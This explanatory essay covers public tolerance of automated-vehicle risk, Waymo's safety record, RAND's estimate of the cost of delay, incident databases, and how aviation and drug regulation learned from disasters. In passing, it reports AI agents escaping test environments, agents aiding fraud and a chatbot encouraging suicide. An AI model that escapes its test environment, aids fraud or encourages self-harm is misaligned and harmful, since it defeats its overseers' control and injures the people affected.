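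*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* supports this result. Participants accepted that automation had made it harder for the driver to intervene, but still mainly blamed the driver. But the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study that found the opposite, so people's reactions probably depend on how researchers present the scenario.

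The Miami jury in the Autopilot case put two thirds of the blame on the driver, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted. If they are right, the public will be too lenient about faults in driver assistance, which is in millions of cars, and may be too harsh on driverless taxis, which number only in the thousands. Awad and colleagues therefore doubt that juries will set adequate safety standards for cars that share control with a driver, and suggest that federal rules may be needed.

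### How safe do people want driverless cars to be?

A driverless car that crashes slightly less often than the average human driver would prevent some injuries, but few people say they would ride in one. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a driverless taxi that avoided 10% of accidents. Most respondents also overrated their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

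In another experiment, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 participants about this bias. Those participants then rated their own driving lower and accepted less skilled human drivers, but did not significantly lower the standard they set for driverless cars. Correcting people's overconfidence in their driving may therefore do little to change their minds about driverless cars.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China to rate how acceptable a series of death rates were. Some saw rates for human-driven cars, and others saw rates for driverless ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe to be rated equally acceptable. Liu, Wang and Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, and got a similar result.

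Such surveys probably exaggerate how much safety people will insist on in practice. South Koreans kept driving even though their country's road death rate was about eight times what half of them said they would accept from human-driven cars. Waymo's half a million rides a week also suggest that many people relax their standards when they can try a driverless car themselves.

Most surveys ask about riding in driverless cars, although people outside the cars are also at risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. It also criticises safety researchers for concentrating on how risky people find automated cars and seldom asking how risky they find the human drivers around them.

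### What does Waymo's record show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven just over 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, it calculates that there were 95% fewer, or 55 fewer crashes.

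These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about three serious crashes instead of 58. With only three, luck could have affected the result. A standard 95% range for a count of three runs from just under one to about nine, which would put the true reduction in serious crashes between 85% and 99%, a very large improvement even at the low end.

Some of the biggest safety gains are for people outside the car, who may be least protected by a company's fear of losing customers. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Sataua reports a similar 93% reduction for pedestrians over the longer distance.

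Outsiders have checked parts of this record. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer-reviewed and Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims are useful evidence because Waymo does not decide who files them, although its own researchers helped write the study. Quartz also mentions the important limit that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped.

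Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may come from a different system than today's. He also points out that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble, so the record is partly the result of human work. Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point for comparison, but thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" for companies to expand.

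Conclusions about deaths are much harder to draw. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025, down from about 1.2 the year before. At either rate, we would expect roughly three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for that period, which also implies about three deaths.

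A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. One or two deaths would be fewer than average, but only weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The national rate also includes rural roads, where crashes kill more people per mile than on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving, so the expected number of deaths in a fair comparison would be lower than three. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable comparisons could take billions of miles of driving.

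Past mileage also cannot rule out a rare failure that affects the whole fleet. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a bad software update could cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake on the same day.

A good average safety record can't settle whether a particular restriction makes sense. Construction zones account for very little of Waymo's mileage, so its cars could be dangerous there and still have an excellent overall record. California's freeway order addressed that weakness while leaving the cars on ordinary streets. A complete shutdown would have done far more harm. Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between March and June. If average human drivers had driven those miles instead, Waymo's own estimates imply about 155 more injury crashes, around ten of them serious.

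### How many lives could waiting cost?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, made the best-known estimate of the harm caused by too much caution. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios they modelled.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
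| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore leads to about half a million more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would improve as they drove more miles, and that early introduction would make them about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They tried 500 combinations of assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

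The estimate depends on people being willing to use the cars. If only one American in nine would ride in a car that is 10% safer, early introduction might not produce the miles of driving on which the estimate is based. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that a lenient policy could backfire if the crashes it allowed put people off driverless cars altogether. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle start-up, and said that he had no influence on the research.

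Waymo's record also suggests that a small fleet may provide much of the learning RAND expected from mass deployment, at least in a few well-mapped cities. Its 270 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, yet its rate of serious crashes is already about 95% below the human benchmark. But the same record makes a long delay harder to defend now, because cars that are already much safer can save lives without the risky early years in RAND's model.

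### Which harms rarely cause a scandal?

Road crashes are unusually easy to count. Police, insurers and hospitals keep records, and companies know how far their cars have driven. For most other AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a collection of news stories. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor and colleagues launched in 2020, takes reports from the public, and its editors group them into incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. More people were using AI and more reporters were writing about it, so the increase does not show that AI became more dangerous.

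In 2024, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents and found that reports can leave an incident's cause, its severity and the system's technical details uncertain, and that editors cannot avoid this uncertainty. A collection that relies on published reports will also leave out whatever reporters miss.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 18% to 47%. No single patient could have noticed the problem, and the researchers found it only by comparing thousands of records.

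Even if victims of a widespread harm notice it, they may struggle to stop it. From 2016, an Australian government system known as Robodebt used crude averages of welfare recipients' annual income to accuse them of owing money. The news widely reported complaints in early 2017, but the government kept demanding repayments on this basis until it conceded a court case in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. Because welfare recipients could not take their business elsewhere, the government had less reason than a company to fear a scandal.

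Secrecy also protects companies and governments from blame. It has done so over the Minab school strike and, for about three months, over the OpenAI agent on Australia's health-statistics site. Someone who loses money to fraud by an AI agent may never find out which model the criminal used, in which case no developer is blamed.

The most worrying case is a catastrophe that no smaller incident precedes. A company can learn from a driverless car that drives into a construction zone. But if a new model were the first that could really help someone make a biological weapon, the harmless failures of earlier models would have given little warning. And if the damage exceeded the developer's assets, fear of liability would have been too weak to stop the release.

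Some people expect smaller disasters to warn everyone in time, and OpenAI did tighten its controls after its agents escaped from test environments without causing a catastrophe. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, hot gas had damaged booster seals on several shuttle flights. Managers came to see the damage as acceptable because each crew had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

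### What did aviation and medicine learn from disasters?

Learning from accidents has helped make flying very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation helped, and so did the way countries handle crashes. Independent investigators recover the flight recorders, publish the causes and recommend changes, which regulators can impose on every airline.

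Airlines and officials also learned to use near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake weeks earlier and reported it, but only United's pilots received a warning. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots at any airline. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to report problems before they lead to a fatal accident.

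This system can still fail. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA calculated that the design, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Investigators had evidence of the danger, but officials gave Boeing too much time to deal with it.

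In medicine, a scandal helped create the requirement that drugs be approved before sale. In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It had not tested the mixture's safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol, and it contained none.

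Reformers had been trying to strengthen the drug law since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug and let the FDA block the sale. Statistics had not been enough to get the bill passed, and Congress might have taken years longer without the outrage.

An incident can also expose conduct that does not show up in safety statistics. Cruise could have had a low crash rate and still left out of its account to officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would not have learned that the company's reports were unreliable.

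### When does learning from incidents work?

Aviation has several advantages that most AI systems lack. A crash is obvious, and investigators who are independent of the airline and have access to the flight recorders can usually trace its cause. Regulators can make every operator whose aircraft have the same fault correct it. Airliner designs stay in service for decades, so old lessons remain useful, and society survives even a terrible crash and can apply what it learned.

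| Harm | Would outsiders notice it? | Could they trace the cause? | Would there be time to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian | Yes | Usually, from the car's data | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a suicide | Often, if the family finds the conversations | Partly, because people dispute the cause | Yes |
| Software unfairly rejects job applicants | Rarely | Only with data on many applicants | Yes, but the harm grows in the meantime |
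| A targeting aid proposes the wrong building | Often | Only with the military's help | Yes, though more people may die first |
| An AI agent helps a criminal commit fraud | The victim would | Rarely | Yes |
| A model helps cause a global catastrophe | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps not |

Companies and governments could address some of these risks better. Regular audits might find unfair rejections even if no victim complains, and a confidential reporting system like NASA's might collect reports of near misses from AI laboratories. Neither would help with a catastrophe that comes without warning, which people have to prevent using only tests and reasoning.

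Developers also replace AI models far more often than airlines replace aircraft, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may be out of date within months. Lessons about the controls around a model can last much longer. For example, requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes a live database is sensible whatever model runs the agent.

### Do laws inherit the bias of the scandals behind them?

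A law can keep money and attention on a scandal for years after the fear has faded. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites under Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1987 EPA study in which Americans ranked these sites above every other environmental problem, including indoor air pollution and the thinning ozone layer. The agency's experts thought several of those other problems were more dangerous than the waste sites.

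The sulfanilamide law worked out better because Congress required evidence of safety for new drugs in general, rather than only banning the poisonous solvent. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that law to delay approval of thalidomide, a sedative later found to have caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Nobody in Congress in 1938 had been thinking about birth defects. A law is more likely to cover risks beyond the scandal that prompted it if legislators address the general problem and leave officials room to apply the law to new cases.

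Adam's Law does some of each, since it combines rules modelled on particular deaths with a broader duty to assess dangers to children.

Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that legislators can also create new dangers while trying to remove the one in the news. For instance, a ban on driverless taxis sends passengers back to human drivers. Sunstein (2001) argues in *The Laws of Fear* that law should follow statistical evidence instead of ordinary people's judgments.

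Slovic would answer that death counts leave out things people are entitled to care about, such as fairness and consent. A pedestrian can reasonably object more to a risk that a taxi company imposes on her than to an equal risk she takes by skiing. That is a good reason to listen to the public about which risks are acceptable, but it gives little reason to trust the public's guesses about how large those risks are.

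To make officials less vulnerable to sudden public alarm, Kuran and Sunstein suggest that agencies compare the costs and benefits of new rules, publish reliable information about risks online, and have outside scientists review their evidence. These measures could help, but Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies that reflect officials' own biases and political pressures, so moving decisions away from the public does not guarantee better ones. The measures would work best for dangers with good statistics, such as road crashes, and less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can measure its probability.

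Legislators sometimes act on such dangers without a disaster, but the results have been weaker. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from AI but requires fewer changes to products than Adam's Law does. The ban in New York's original RAISE Act had no victims' families to defend it and was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul.
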